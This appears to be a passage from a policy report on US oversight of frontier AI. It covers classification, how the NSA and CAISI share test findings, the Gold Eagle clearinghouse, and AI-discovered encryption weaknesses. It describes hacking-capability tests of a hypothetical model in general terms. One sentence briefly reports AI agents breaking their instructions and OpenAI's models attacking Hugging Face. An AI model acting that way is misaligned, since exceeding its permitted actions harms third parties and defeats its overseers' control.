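Critics can reply that the DNI's office exists to deal with threats from abroad. Its staff have little reason to know how chatbots affect children or whether a hospital's AI system treats patients fairly. Companies wary of sharing information with spies might also be less candid with the DNI than with a civilian regulator.

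Secrecy is another difficulty. When senators asked Clayton how he would tell the public about findings that conflicted with the president's views, he wrote that the intelligence community "informs senior policy makers, not the public", although he said disclosure should depend only on the public's need to know and the need to protect sources. That position is reasonable for a DNI but much less suitable for someone who makes policy for a whole industry, because companies and voters need to see the evidence behind a rule to challenge it.

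The most serious objection is that policy goals could bias the analysis. A DNI is supposed to tell the president what is true without favoring a course of action, but the task force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. If Clayton wanted light regulation, an assessment that China was only two months behind would help him. If he wanted tighter controls on chip exports, he might be more interested in evidence of smuggling.

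At the time of Clayton's confirmation, Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, asked him whether China and other adversaries were probably trying to discourage the construction of AI data centers in the United States. Clayton said he did not know of any intelligence on this, but agreed to have the agencies monitor foreign propagandists, according to the committee. Foreign governments may well be stirring up this debate, but many residents oppose data centers because they worry about noise or their electricity bills. An official trying to promote AI could use a true report about a few foreign accounts to dismiss those residents' concerns.

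Clayton's promises should help protect analysts' independence. In his *Statement of Jay Clayton* (2026), he said intelligence should be "timely, objective, and independent". He also told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that senior leaders should never replace career analysts' assessments with their own, and that he would notify Congress if it happened. Analysts who think their views have been suppressed can go to an ombudsman. Some senators still doubted his independence, and at his hearing he gave "muddled answers" about who won the 2020 election, according to The Record's *Trump's DNI pick grilled about election security, voter fraud* (2026).

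These promises cover changes to an assessment, but a leader can influence the analysis without changing the text. For example, he can ask ten questions about Chinese progress and none about Chinese safety failures, or declassify only the findings that support his policy.

Clayton should probably be on the task force because his access to intelligence is useful, but someone else could lead it. If he stays in charge, career analysts should brief the other members directly on China, including any disagreements among the agencies, before he recommends a policy. He should also publish an unclassified estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models, with a confidence level, so that outside researchers can compare it with their own tests.

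## Classification and what civilian agencies learn

Before Clayton could publish an estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models, someone would have to decide which parts were safe to release. The same applies to anything the NSA learns by testing an American model. Classification keeps secrets from foreign governments, but it also slows warnings to other American agencies, and slows them even more to hospitals and utilities.

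### How officials share secrets

Perhaps two thousand people have the authority to decide that new information is secret. Executive Order 13526 gives it to the president, the vice president, agency heads and officials to whom they have formally delegated it. The other people with clearances, about four million in the late 2010s, mostly apply decisions already made. An NSA analyst who summarizes a Top Secret test must mark her summary Top Secret too, unless she leaves out whatever made the test secret. To identify that information, she usually consults a classification guide, which lists secret facts and their levels. One overcautious guide can therefore keep thousands of later documents secret.

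Under the order, officials may not classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment, and they should leave it unclassified when they seriously doubt that it needs to be secret. They can classify only information that the government owns, controls or has produced. The NSA can therefore classify a flaw it finds in hospital software, but a private researcher who finds the same flaw can post it online.

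Before a cleared reader can see a secret document, whoever holds it must agree that the reader has a need to know. An NSA officer who knows little about CAISI might deny its scientists access in good faith.

An agency that receives a secret can normally pass it to other agencies whose staff meet these conditions. But the agency that produced it can mark it "originator controlled", and then recipients need that agency's permission to share it or use it in their own reports. The marking protects sources, because the originating agency may be the only one that knows which details would expose them. It can also force a CISA analyst who has read an NSA report to wait days for permission to warn anyone.

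She also has to read the report in an approved place. Agencies keep their most sensitive intelligence in secure rooms with alarms and soundproofing, and visitors leave their phones outside. The computers there run on separate networks for Secret and Top Secret material, with no ordinary connection to the internet, so she can't simply forward a warning to a hospital.

The usual solution is to write a less secret version, which intelligence agencies call a tearline. The name comes from paper reports, where the version without sources was at the bottom of the page so that a reader could tear it off. For example, "an intercepted message shows that a foreign service bought this software" might become "foreign hackers are interested in this software". This takes minutes if the author writes both versions at once, but it can take weeks if someone asks later and several offices have to approve the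 wording.

### A flaw in a hospital system

Suppose the NSA tests Heron, the imaginary American model, in March 2027. The testers set up a practice copy of Wardline, an imaginary records system that 900 hospitals use. Within 40 minutes, Heron finds a previously unknown flaw in the login page and reaches the patient records. The NSA classifies the result Top Secret.

The NSA's report would cover the flaw, Heron's ability to exploit it, Heron's score against the secret threshold and how the testers ran the test. It might also say that the NSA chose Wardline because it had overheard a foreign service discussing the system. A hospital needs to know only the flaw and how to fix it.

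The government doesn't publish figures on how long such sharing takes, so the waits below are rough estimates.

| Recipient | What it may receive | Likely wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared CISA analyst | The full report, if the NSA agrees that she needs it | Hours to days |
| CAISI | The full report for cleared staff, or only a summary | Days to weeks, or never |
| Hospital | A patch, and advice on what to do until it is installed | Three weeks to three months, or days in an emergency |
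| Congressional committee | A secret briefing for the intelligence committees, probably less for others | Days to months |
| State hospital regulator | The public alert, and perhaps a Secret-level summary | About as long as the hospital |

The CISA analyst has a strong claim because her agency helps design the tests. But she can't warn Wardline's maker until the government decides to disclose the flaw. Under a charter the White House published in 2017, an agency that finds an unknown flaw submits it to a board, which weighs fixing it against keeping it for spying. Other agencies have five business days to say whether they have an interest. If the board chooses disclosure, the government should tell the maker within seven more business days if possible. The charter gave seats to Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, but not to the health department. The June order does not mention this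 process, so it is unclear whether flaws found during AI tests go through it.

The NSA's record with such flaws is mixed. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in Windows, and the two published a fix and a warning on the same day. But The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had kept an earlier Windows flaw secret for more than five years. Hackers stole and published the NSA's tool for exploiting it, and in May 2017 the WannaCry attack used the same method and disrupted about a third of the English health service's trusts. Microsoft had issued a patch two months before, but many organizations had not installed it.

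CAISI has a weaker claim to the report than CISA because the NSA director does not have to consult the Commerce Department about Heron's label. CAISI might find the flaw itself if it tested Heron under its own agreement with the developer, but that agreement might require it to keep the details private even if no one had classified them.

Members of Congress can receive classified briefings without background investigations, though their staff need them. By law, intelligence agencies must keep the two congressional intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of their intelligence activities. But an agency's lawyers could argue that testing an American product is not an intelligence activity. The committees that oversee hospitals or NIST have less claim to a briefing. Informal briefings can work, as when General Rudd told Senator Warner about the Mythos tests. But Warner could give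 the public only one alarming sentence about them, and outsiders could not check it.

A state regulator would usually have to wait for the public alert. State officials who have clearances are normally cleared only to Secret, under an executive order President Obama signed in 2010. Even if the regulator saw a Secret summary, she couldn't quote it in an order telling a hospital to replace Wardline.

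In an emergency, the classification order allows an agency head to share classified information with someone who lacks a clearance when this is necessary to deal with an imminent threat to life. If attackers were already shutting down Wardline, the NSA could use this exception to warn hospitals at once. Using it would be harder to justify if only an unreleased model was known to have found the flaw.

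Warnings can spread faster when a flaw is found outside the government, as a case from November 2026 shows. Calif, an American technology company, found a flaw in the widely used Java software that could let attackers run their own code on a victim's computer. UPI, citing Politico, reported that AI tools had helped find it. On November 17, CISA published an alert and Java's owner, Oracle, issued a fix, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026). Because the alert was public, a CISA analyst, a senator and a state regulator could all read it that same day. By the next day hospitals were racing to "patch before they hack", as an American Hospital Association adviser put it.

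A hospital that read the alert still had a lot to do. CISA warned that copies of Java might be hidden inside other products and missing from software inventories. It told organizations to start by patching systems exposed to the internet, and suggested temporary measures for those that couldn't patch immediately. A day later, the number of hospitals that had finished was unknown.

### The TRAINS Taskforce and CAISI's classified tests

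The TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security) Taskforce is the most direct link between CAISI and the NSA. Besides the NSA, its founding members included CISA, the Energy Department and its laboratories, and the National Institutes of Health, so a finding about Wardline could reach experts on both hacking and medicine through one group.

But CAISI convenes the taskforce, so the NSA would have to choose to bring the finding to it. The best public evidence that the taskforce still works is NIST's May 2026 notice, which described the taskforce's members as experts who regularly give feedback on evaluations. That is encouraging, but it comes from the taskforce's host and doesn't show how often the NSA shares its results. The government has apparently not published any case in which the taskforce changed a test or got a flaw fixed.

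CAISI can also run tests in classified settings, where it can use secret attack methods or check whether a model would help with a real intelligence target. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the three companies' models would go through classified testing. NIST said only that the agreements "support" such testing, and it did not say how many of CAISI's more than 40 evaluations had involved classified work.

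Under this arrangement, a CAISI scientist who uses a secret NSA method in a test learns more, but she may have to classify the results, which limits what she can publish. CAISI could reduce this problem by running the ordinary parts of a test outside the secure room and keeping those results separate.

### The vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury until July 2, 2026, to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on July 14 and said it was already operating, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury houses it, with help from CISA and the Defense Department. Gold Eagle is the best channel for the Wardline flaw because the NSA could send the flaw there without mentioning Heron or the test.

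Reports come in through VINCE, an existing platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software on the platform removes duplicates and helps sort the reports. Engineers from industry and government then check the flaws, decide which are most urgent and work on fixes. A flaw in Wardline would go to its maker, and hospitals would later get the patch. In July officials were still building a way to share details of flaws without leaks.

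Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, said a well-run clearinghouse "would convert AI noise into defensive signal", according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). She also warned that the institute had too few analysts for a program this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. The White House said Gold Eagle would rely on "existing authorities and resources", which does not suggest much new money.

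Other experts thought the clearinghouse would be most useful after someone had found a flaw. The government knows which industries foreign hackers are targeting, so it can tell a hospital which of fifty patches to install first. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, an AI coding security company, saw no need for the program and wanted the government to rehire CISA's staff and rebuild its old partnerships instead. His company works in this market, but he has a point about CISA, since Congress had already given that agency much of this work.

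Faster warnings help only if organizations can act on them. Muncaster (2026), in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management*, quoted a security executive saying that federal agencies were already missing mandatory deadlines in CISA's list of more than 1,600 flaws that attackers had used. A rural hospital with one technician is likely to be further behind. Geller (2026), in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*, reported that the government launched such a program in October. That help may protect patients more than faster warnings would.

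Companies also need legal protection before they report flaws in their own products. GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* quotes Shane Barney, a former federal security official, who thought vague protections could discourage them from reporting, especially when a flaw had no fix. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, points companies to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits their liability for sharing threat information. The law was due to expire on September 30, 2026. In July, a White House official said Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law was not renewed.

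The clearinghouse is also an attractive target, because a foreign intelligence service that broke into it could get a list of unfixed flaws. The NSA could help guard it, but it would be safer still if it kept each flaw's details for as short a time as possible.

There seem to be no published figures on how many flaws Gold Eagle has helped to fix, or how quickly. In August, Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline, warning that otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The Treasury could publish monthly totals and typical repair times without identifying any unfixed flaws.

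### Joint public advisories

Public advisories reach everyone at once, and agencies that sign one together can combine classified and public evidence. The September advisory on distillation named companies, models and methods, and CISA would have had difficulty writing it without the intelligence agencies.

It was also slow, coming seven months after American developers complained publicly. The joint guidance on AI agents that break their instructions came out three months after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. Some of the delay was probably unavoidable, because several agencies had to agree on the text. A hospital facing an active attack would do better with a short alert from CISA alone, like the one on Java, and a longer joint advisory later.

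Neither the NSA nor CISA has shown how many organizations changed their security because of these advisories. A fairly cheap survey of hospitals a month after an alert could measure this.

### The dispute over CAISI's publications

In 2026 government officials also argued over findings that were not necessarily secret. On May 5, CAISI announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Lawfare, it took the notice down that Friday because of what The Washington Post described as "sensitivity" from the White House. The Post's sources described a "knife fight" between the Commerce Department and national security aides.

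The following Monday, the old link to the notice led to an error message and later to CAISI's main page, according to Rozen (2026), in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The White House and the Commerce Department did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions. The removal looks more like part of a dispute over which agency should be in charge than an attempt to keep the agreements from foreign governments, since the press had already reported them.

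Later that month, White House plans for the June order appeared to favor the intelligence agencies, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role*. Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for those agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, but he also wanted the Commerce Department involved.

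On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the government put the order into effect. The Journal cited unnamed sources and named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. A White House spokeswoman told the Journal that many agencies were contributing to Trump's AI plans, but she did not address the pause.

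Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, objected in a June 26 letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios. His office published the letter four days later under a headline calling for CAISI to "resume publishing". Budd defended CAISI's work on Chinese models and argued that public findings help other researchers build better tests. He also praised the NSA's expertise and wanted the two agencies to work together. He asked officials to allow publication "to the extent possible", which would still let them withhold real secrets.

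Budd also wrote that the order let the NSA director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. But the order reads more naturally as letting the director decide only which models pass the threshold, and leaving decisions about sharing to the three departments that design the test. On that reading, the Treasury and CISA could press for more sharing even if the NSA was reluctant.

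CAISI's leadership was unstable throughout the dispute. The Commerce Department hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, left in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks, according to Mitchell, but it had not done so by November.

Members of Congress began asking in August why CAISI had stopped publishing. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News reported on November 8 that the halt continued, and no later report suggests that it has ended. CAISI helped write the October guidance on AI agents, so it can still publish advice. In July its parent agency, NIST, unveiled a platform for grading AI models (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). But neither the guidance nor the platform replaces CAISI's reports on what particular models can do.

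Some people quoted by the Associated Press thought closer ties to the White House could bring more attention and money to CAISI, whose budget is only $10 million a year. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to please the industry. The public can't easily judge who is right without seeing the findings.

### What secrecy protects

The case for secrecy is strongest before a flaw is fixed. *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) reports that in December 2026 attackers began exploiting flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records system, within 24 hours of their public disclosure. If the NSA published the Wardline flaw before its maker had a patch, hospitals would have very little time to protect themselves.

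This protection does not last long, because once a patch is out, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to find roughly where the flaw was. Cybersecurity Dive reported that hackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. Once Wardline's maker releases its patch, hospitals need clear instructions more than secrecy.

A published test might also show attackers which model to use, or which kinds of system that model attacks best. Developers could train their models on published questions. If the NSA tested Wardline because of an intercepted message, publishing its choice of target could reveal the interception to a foreign service. Officials may even classify a collection of harmless facts if together they reveal a secret. For example, fifty published test results might show which industries the NSA feared an enemy would attack.

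These are good reasons to hide the test questions, working attacks and intelligence sources, but weaker reasons to hide a general result such as "this model can take over a poorly defended company network", particularly once the model is on sale to the public.

### What openness allows

A hospital's security chief might spend her budget differently if she knew that a new model could break into systems like hers. She could speed up a planned software replacement or take an old server off the internet. If that finding is classified, she has no reason to act until she receives an alert.

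Researchers need to see tests to find mistakes in them. If the NSA accidentally gave Heron a password in its practice network, the model would look far more dangerous than it was. Someone outside the government might notice this from a description of the test. Fewer people inside the government would have the chance, and some of them would work for the agency that made the mistake.

Legislators have the same problem. A member of the intelligence committee may know that a model is dangerous but be unable to tell colleagues why they should vote for a testing bill. Meanwhile, companies that oppose the bill can publish any favorable results they choose.

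Outsiders have also struggled to get the testing rules, which should be less sensitive than the results. In August the White House did not disclose the testing metrics in its voluntary framework or when companies would start using it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act. In September the government released 132 pages, almost all blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

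Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, called secret terms and criteria "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". She also argued that openness could prevent honest mistakes. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but Cairncross's office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

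El-Mallawany's argument is convincing when applied to the framework, because officials could publish its rules without revealing the test questions. A competitor that can't see the rules can't tell whether officials are treating it fairly.

### Summaries, delays and clearances

The British government publishes much more. Its AI Security Institute, CAISI's counterpart, has about eight times CAISI's budget. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 said that models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks on average. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had become the first model to take over one of its simulated company networks. The institute described the network as small and weakly defended, which helped readers judge how far to trust the result.

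Defenders learned from those reports that AI hacking was improving quickly, and the reports did not give attackers a working method. They may have helped a few criminals choose a model, but developers often advertise the same abilities. The British institute presumably withholds some results too. It is a civilian body, so CAISI could copy its approach completely, but the NSA could not. CAISI's predecessor published joint reports with the British institute in late 2024 on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including the models' hacking results.

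The government could require NSA testers to write an unclassified summary of each test at the same time as the secret report. The summary might name the model and state the broad type of system it attacked, whether it had human help and whether its safeguards were on. The NSA would choose what to include, which is a weakness, but the outside assessors proposed by the Federation of American Scientists could check the summary against the full results.

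Delayed release would suit individual flaws. The institute behind VINCE normally publishes a flaw 45 days after receiving a report, even if there is no patch, though it makes exceptions. The government could follow a similar rule for AI tests and let an official extend the deadline in writing when a hospital or power company needed longer. Without a deadline, an agency can easily keep postponing the decision, because nobody outside knows it is pending.

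More clearances would help CAISI and some congressional staff. They would help hospitals much less, because background investigations often take months and a cleared security chief still couldn't share classified information with her uncleared technicians. A few cleared specialists at a hospital association could be useful if the NSA let them help write warnings for everyone else.

The NSA should separate the warning for hospitals about the Wardline flaw from the report on Heron on the first day. It could report the flaw to the maker through the clearinghouse, share the full report with cleared staff at CISA and CAISI, and brief the intelligence committees. Hospitals would get the patch and plain instructions as soon as both were ready, and CAISI could publish a short account of Heron's abilities when the model went on sale.

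## The encryption findings of 2026

The Wardline flaw is imaginary, but in December 2026 the NSA had to warn the public about real weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet, without revealing what they were. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

### What encryption protects

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* lists everyday uses in bank logins, private calls, Wi-Fi networks, cars and city power grids.

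When a patient's phone connects to a hospital's website, the two computers have to agree on an encryption key while others may be listening. The phone also needs a digital signature to prove that the website is genuine. Both steps usually rely on arithmetic that is easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. In RSA, for example, anyone can multiply two large prime numbers, but an attacker has to recover them from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem and gets similar protection from much shorter keys.

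A mathematical weakness in a cryptographic method affects every program that uses it, even if the programmers made no mistakes, whereas a software bug is usually in one program that its maker can patch. Engineers have to replace the method in browsers, servers and phones, and both ends of a connection must support the new one. Software updates also carry digital signatures, so an attacker who could forge them might pass off malware as an official patch. Replacing the method can't protect messages that a spy has already recorded and can decrypt later.

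The danger depends on how much work the weakness saves an attacker. Before these findings, the best publicly known attack on a common 256-bit elliptic curve took about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 11 trillion years. If a new method cut the work to 2¹¹⁰ steps, the same machine would still need 41 million years, but at 2⁸⁰ steps it would finish in two weeks. Cryptographers might call the curve "broken" in either case, and the word can badly mislead people outside the field.

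### Two separate findings

On November 30, Anthropic published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind new NIST standards designed to withstand quantum computers. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), Anthropic's unreleased models had found a theoretical attack on these "post-quantum" standards, but independent cryptographers said it was not practical. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat and told organizations to keep to their existing timelines, according to *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026).

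Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the other findings, which concern encryption that people use now. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) said that these weaknesses had always existed, did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The newsletter writer BagheeraAltered (2026) wrote in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* that the companies did not say which algorithms were weak, whether an attack would need a quantum computer or what it would cost.

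The NSA's warning is easy to confuse with the lattice papers because it came only two days after them. The confusion could do damage, because someone who thought the lattice attack was the emergency might delay moving to post-quantum encryption, which is the remedy for the other weaknesses.

The best public clues to which algorithms are affected come from the NSA's guidance, which told operators to look for a list of older methods that included most elliptic curves but not RSA. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) inferred that the popular 256-bit curves, P-256 and Curve25519, were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". He also thought the attack worked on ordinary computers, because a new quantum method would not be a significant threat without much better quantum computers.

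The list alone is weak evidence, because the NSA was repeating which methods it had already approved. Its advice on stopgaps is more informative. For systems that could not yet use post-quantum signatures, the NSA suggested large RSA keys or the bigger curve P-384, and it accepted smaller RSA keys for some old equipment. It apparently made no such allowance for P-256. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier also said a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken. This evidence makes Valsorda's guess quite plausible, but neither the government nor the companies have confirmed it.

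### From private talks to public warnings

Most of what is known about the months before December comes from unnamed sources. The main accounts are VandeHei's Axios report, which also covered models that were held back, and a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | The administration and AI companies begin private talks | Reported, no source named |
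| October | Anthropic puts its cryptography research on hold | One unnamed source |
| November | Google brings its research almost to a standstill | Unnamed sources |
| November 30 | Anthropic publishes its lattice papers | Documented |
| December 2 | The NSA issues its warning and guidance, and a joint statement with CISA and the National Cyber Director's office | Documented |
| December 3 | A British official confirms a new weakness in algorithms now in use | Named official |
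| December 3 | NIST issues a statement | Documented |
| December 3 | The New York Times reports that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause | Unnamed sources |
| December 5 | Anthropic and OpenAI confirm their findings, and the DNI comments | Documented |
| December 6 | Reuters reports that the NSA may restrict such research | Unnamed sources |

According to VandeHei, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This is consistent with the companies' later statement if the weaknesses reduce the computing power needed for an attack but still leave it very high.

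The administration then asked them to pause. VandeHei did not know whether all of them had paused, but Reuters' sources said they had, at the NSA's request. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the New York Times added that the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Several news organizations therefore reported a request, though they may have shared sources. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to confirming it on a podcast, saying that the government had "correctly" decided it should control such work.

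In June, President Trump ordered a faster move to post-quantum encryption in Executive Order 14412. On December 2 the NSA urged the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office told the public that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Both messages could be true, because a military secret that must last twenty years is at risk if an enemy can decrypt it in five, even if nobody can break into bank accounts today.

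Many people nevertheless found the messages confusing. Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been briefed on "a big deal". He told people to assume that RSA and elliptic curves were both affected (Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*), then backed off and told them to follow the NSA's guidelines (Shostack, 2026, *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*). Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption (Geller, 2026, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*). The price of bitcoin, which relies on a 256-bit elliptic curve to prove ownership, fell sharply. By Saturday, a US official had told Axios that people didn't need to hoard food.

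The DNI, Jay Clayton, issued a statement that day alongside the companies'. He called it "critical" that frontier developers act responsibly and praised their cooperation with the government, but added nothing about the weaknesses. As head of the federal AI task force, he had reason to reassure the public, but he could have explained more fully why the agencies' messages had seemed to conflict.

### Who learned, and when

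If VandeHei is right, CAISI heard from the companies as well as the NSA, so at least one civilian unit knew early. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, sets the encryption standards that most civilian organizations follow, but it said nothing publicly until the evening of December 3, more than a day after the NSA's warning.

NIST (2026) wrote that it had assessed the research "reported by Anthropic" and remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and it told organizations to move to them faster. Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, pointed out that this assessment seemed to cover the lattice papers and not the private disclosures. It is therefore unclear whether NIST's cryptographers had seen the findings most relevant to the standards they were asking people to abandon.

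CISA knew enough by December 2 to sign the joint statement, but the date it learned of the findings is not public. The date Britain learned of them is not public either. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said his agency learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He called the discovery new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it.

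Whitehouse's confirmation is useful because it came from a named official outside the United States. It is only partly independent, since the British got the information from the Americans, but his use of the word "valid" suggests British experts had examined it. The NCSC kept its timetable, under which organizations should move their most important systems by the end of 2030. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already had post-quantum protection.

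Cloudflare got a briefing and was one of eight large technology companies that endorsed the NSA's guidance on December 2. Hospitals and small internet providers presumably learned from the news that evening. According to VandeHei, even the AI companies had not expected the NSA to go public so soon.

### What defenders could do without the details

Operators could do a lot without knowing what the flaw was, because the replacement already existed. The NSA told them to list the algorithms that each system uses to agree on keys, sign data and check certificates. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the NSA aimed this guidance mainly at the most sensitive government networks and their contractors, but that some of the methods it wanted removed are common on ordinary websites.

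Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, recommended starting with the way computers agree on keys, since that protects messages from spies who are recording them now. Operators can often do this by updating software to use a hybrid, which combines an elliptic curve with a post-quantum method so that an attacker has to break both. The NSA had opposed hybrids but now accepted one that combines Curve25519 with a NIST standard, because so much software already supports it.

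Signatures take longer to replace. A phone that accepts both old and new signatures can still be fooled by a forged old one, so it is secure only once it stops trusting every weak key. Google plans to have its Chrome browser stop trusting P-256 keys from certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for websites, on March 15, 2027. Let's Encrypt, a free certificate authority, hopes to offer quantum-resistant certificates from early February. Cloudflare moved its deadline for a full transition from 2029 to 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish theirs in the first half of 2027.

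The missing details still made it hard to set priorities. Suppose a hospital has 200 old devices that use RSA and a patient website that uses P-256. If Valsorda is right, the hospital should start with the website, but if it followed Prince's first warning, it might spend half its budget on the devices. It also can't judge how quickly to act without knowing whether an attack costs $100,000 or $10 billion.

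Soghoian worried that people would rush the upgrade without enough planning and testing, and take down important systems. The NSA's advice to build "crypto-agility", the ability to swap algorithms without rebuilding a system, would make the next such change easier (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Crypto-agility doesn't help much with a device whose maker never planned for a change.

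### Did secrecy help?

Keeping the method secret probably prevented some harm, because many defenders need months to replace certificates and equipment. There are no public reports of anyone exploiting the weaknesses, though a spy who decrypts recorded traffic leaves no trace on the victim's computers.

Hiding the fact that there was a problem is harder to justify. The NSA's December 2 warning revealed no method, and NIST had finished its main post-quantum standards in 2024, so the government could have told operators to hurry as soon as it had checked the findings. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months as of December 6, which puts its start in early or mid-October. If a discovery prompted that pause, the public warning came about seven weeks later. A hospital that had switched to hybrid encryption at the start of the pause would have protected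 everything its patients sent during those weeks.

Some of the delay may have been necessary, because checking new mathematics takes time and a false alarm could have caused the same panic. The companies are withholding their exact discovery dates, so outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was spent checking.

The weaknesses may not stay secret for long. Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses separately, which suggests that another capable lab could too. One of Reuters' sources said some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, although CAISI estimated in May that the gap was eight months. If 90 days is right, the seven weeks before the warning used up more than half of the lead.

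Officials wanted the research paused partly because China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. But the pause also prevents the companies from finding out how far the weaknesses extend, including whether RSA is safe enough to use as a stopgap.

Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering whether to go further and require companies to give it a first look at significant code-breaking results. It was also considering security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial users can do. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. One source said some foreign cryptographers feared the government would classify their own work and bar them from reading it. Soghoian told Reuters that there was "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Industry leaders and independent experts argue that such controls would hurt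 national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

A first look would also give the NSA a chance to exploit a weakness before anyone else could repair it. Soghoian asked whether the agency, which says it is the largest American employer of mathematicians, already knew about these weaknesses. He offered no evidence that it did, and said only people with access to classified information could answer. He also thought the government's process for deciding whether to disclose flaws probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. In this case, the NSA told everyone to move to stronger encryption, which will eventually make its own spying harder.

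### Cooperation or luck?

VandeHei saw the episode as "smart, proactive thinking". The companies found the weaknesses before any known attack, took them to the government and kept the methods private. The NSA issued practical advice and dropped its objection to hybrids, and eight companies that run much of the internet backed it the same day. Allies got a classified briefing. A formal regulator might not have moved faster.

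The government heard about the weaknesses because the companies chose to tell it. Executive Order 14409 does not require developers to report what their models discover, and its tests of hacking ability might not include months of mathematical research. California's incident law would not normally apply either, since a theoretical discovery has not hurt anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI had good reasons to tell the government, because they use the same encryption themselves and want good relations with Washington. A small company hoping to sell the method, or a foreign lab that reports to its own government, would have different incentives.

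The cooperation was real, but it is a poor substitute for a rule. Congress could require AI developers to report any serious weakness in widely used encryption to the NSA, CISA and NIST at the same time. It could also require the government to tell the public which kinds of encryption to replace first, perhaps within 30 days after experts confirm the finding. The method of attack could stay secret for much longer.
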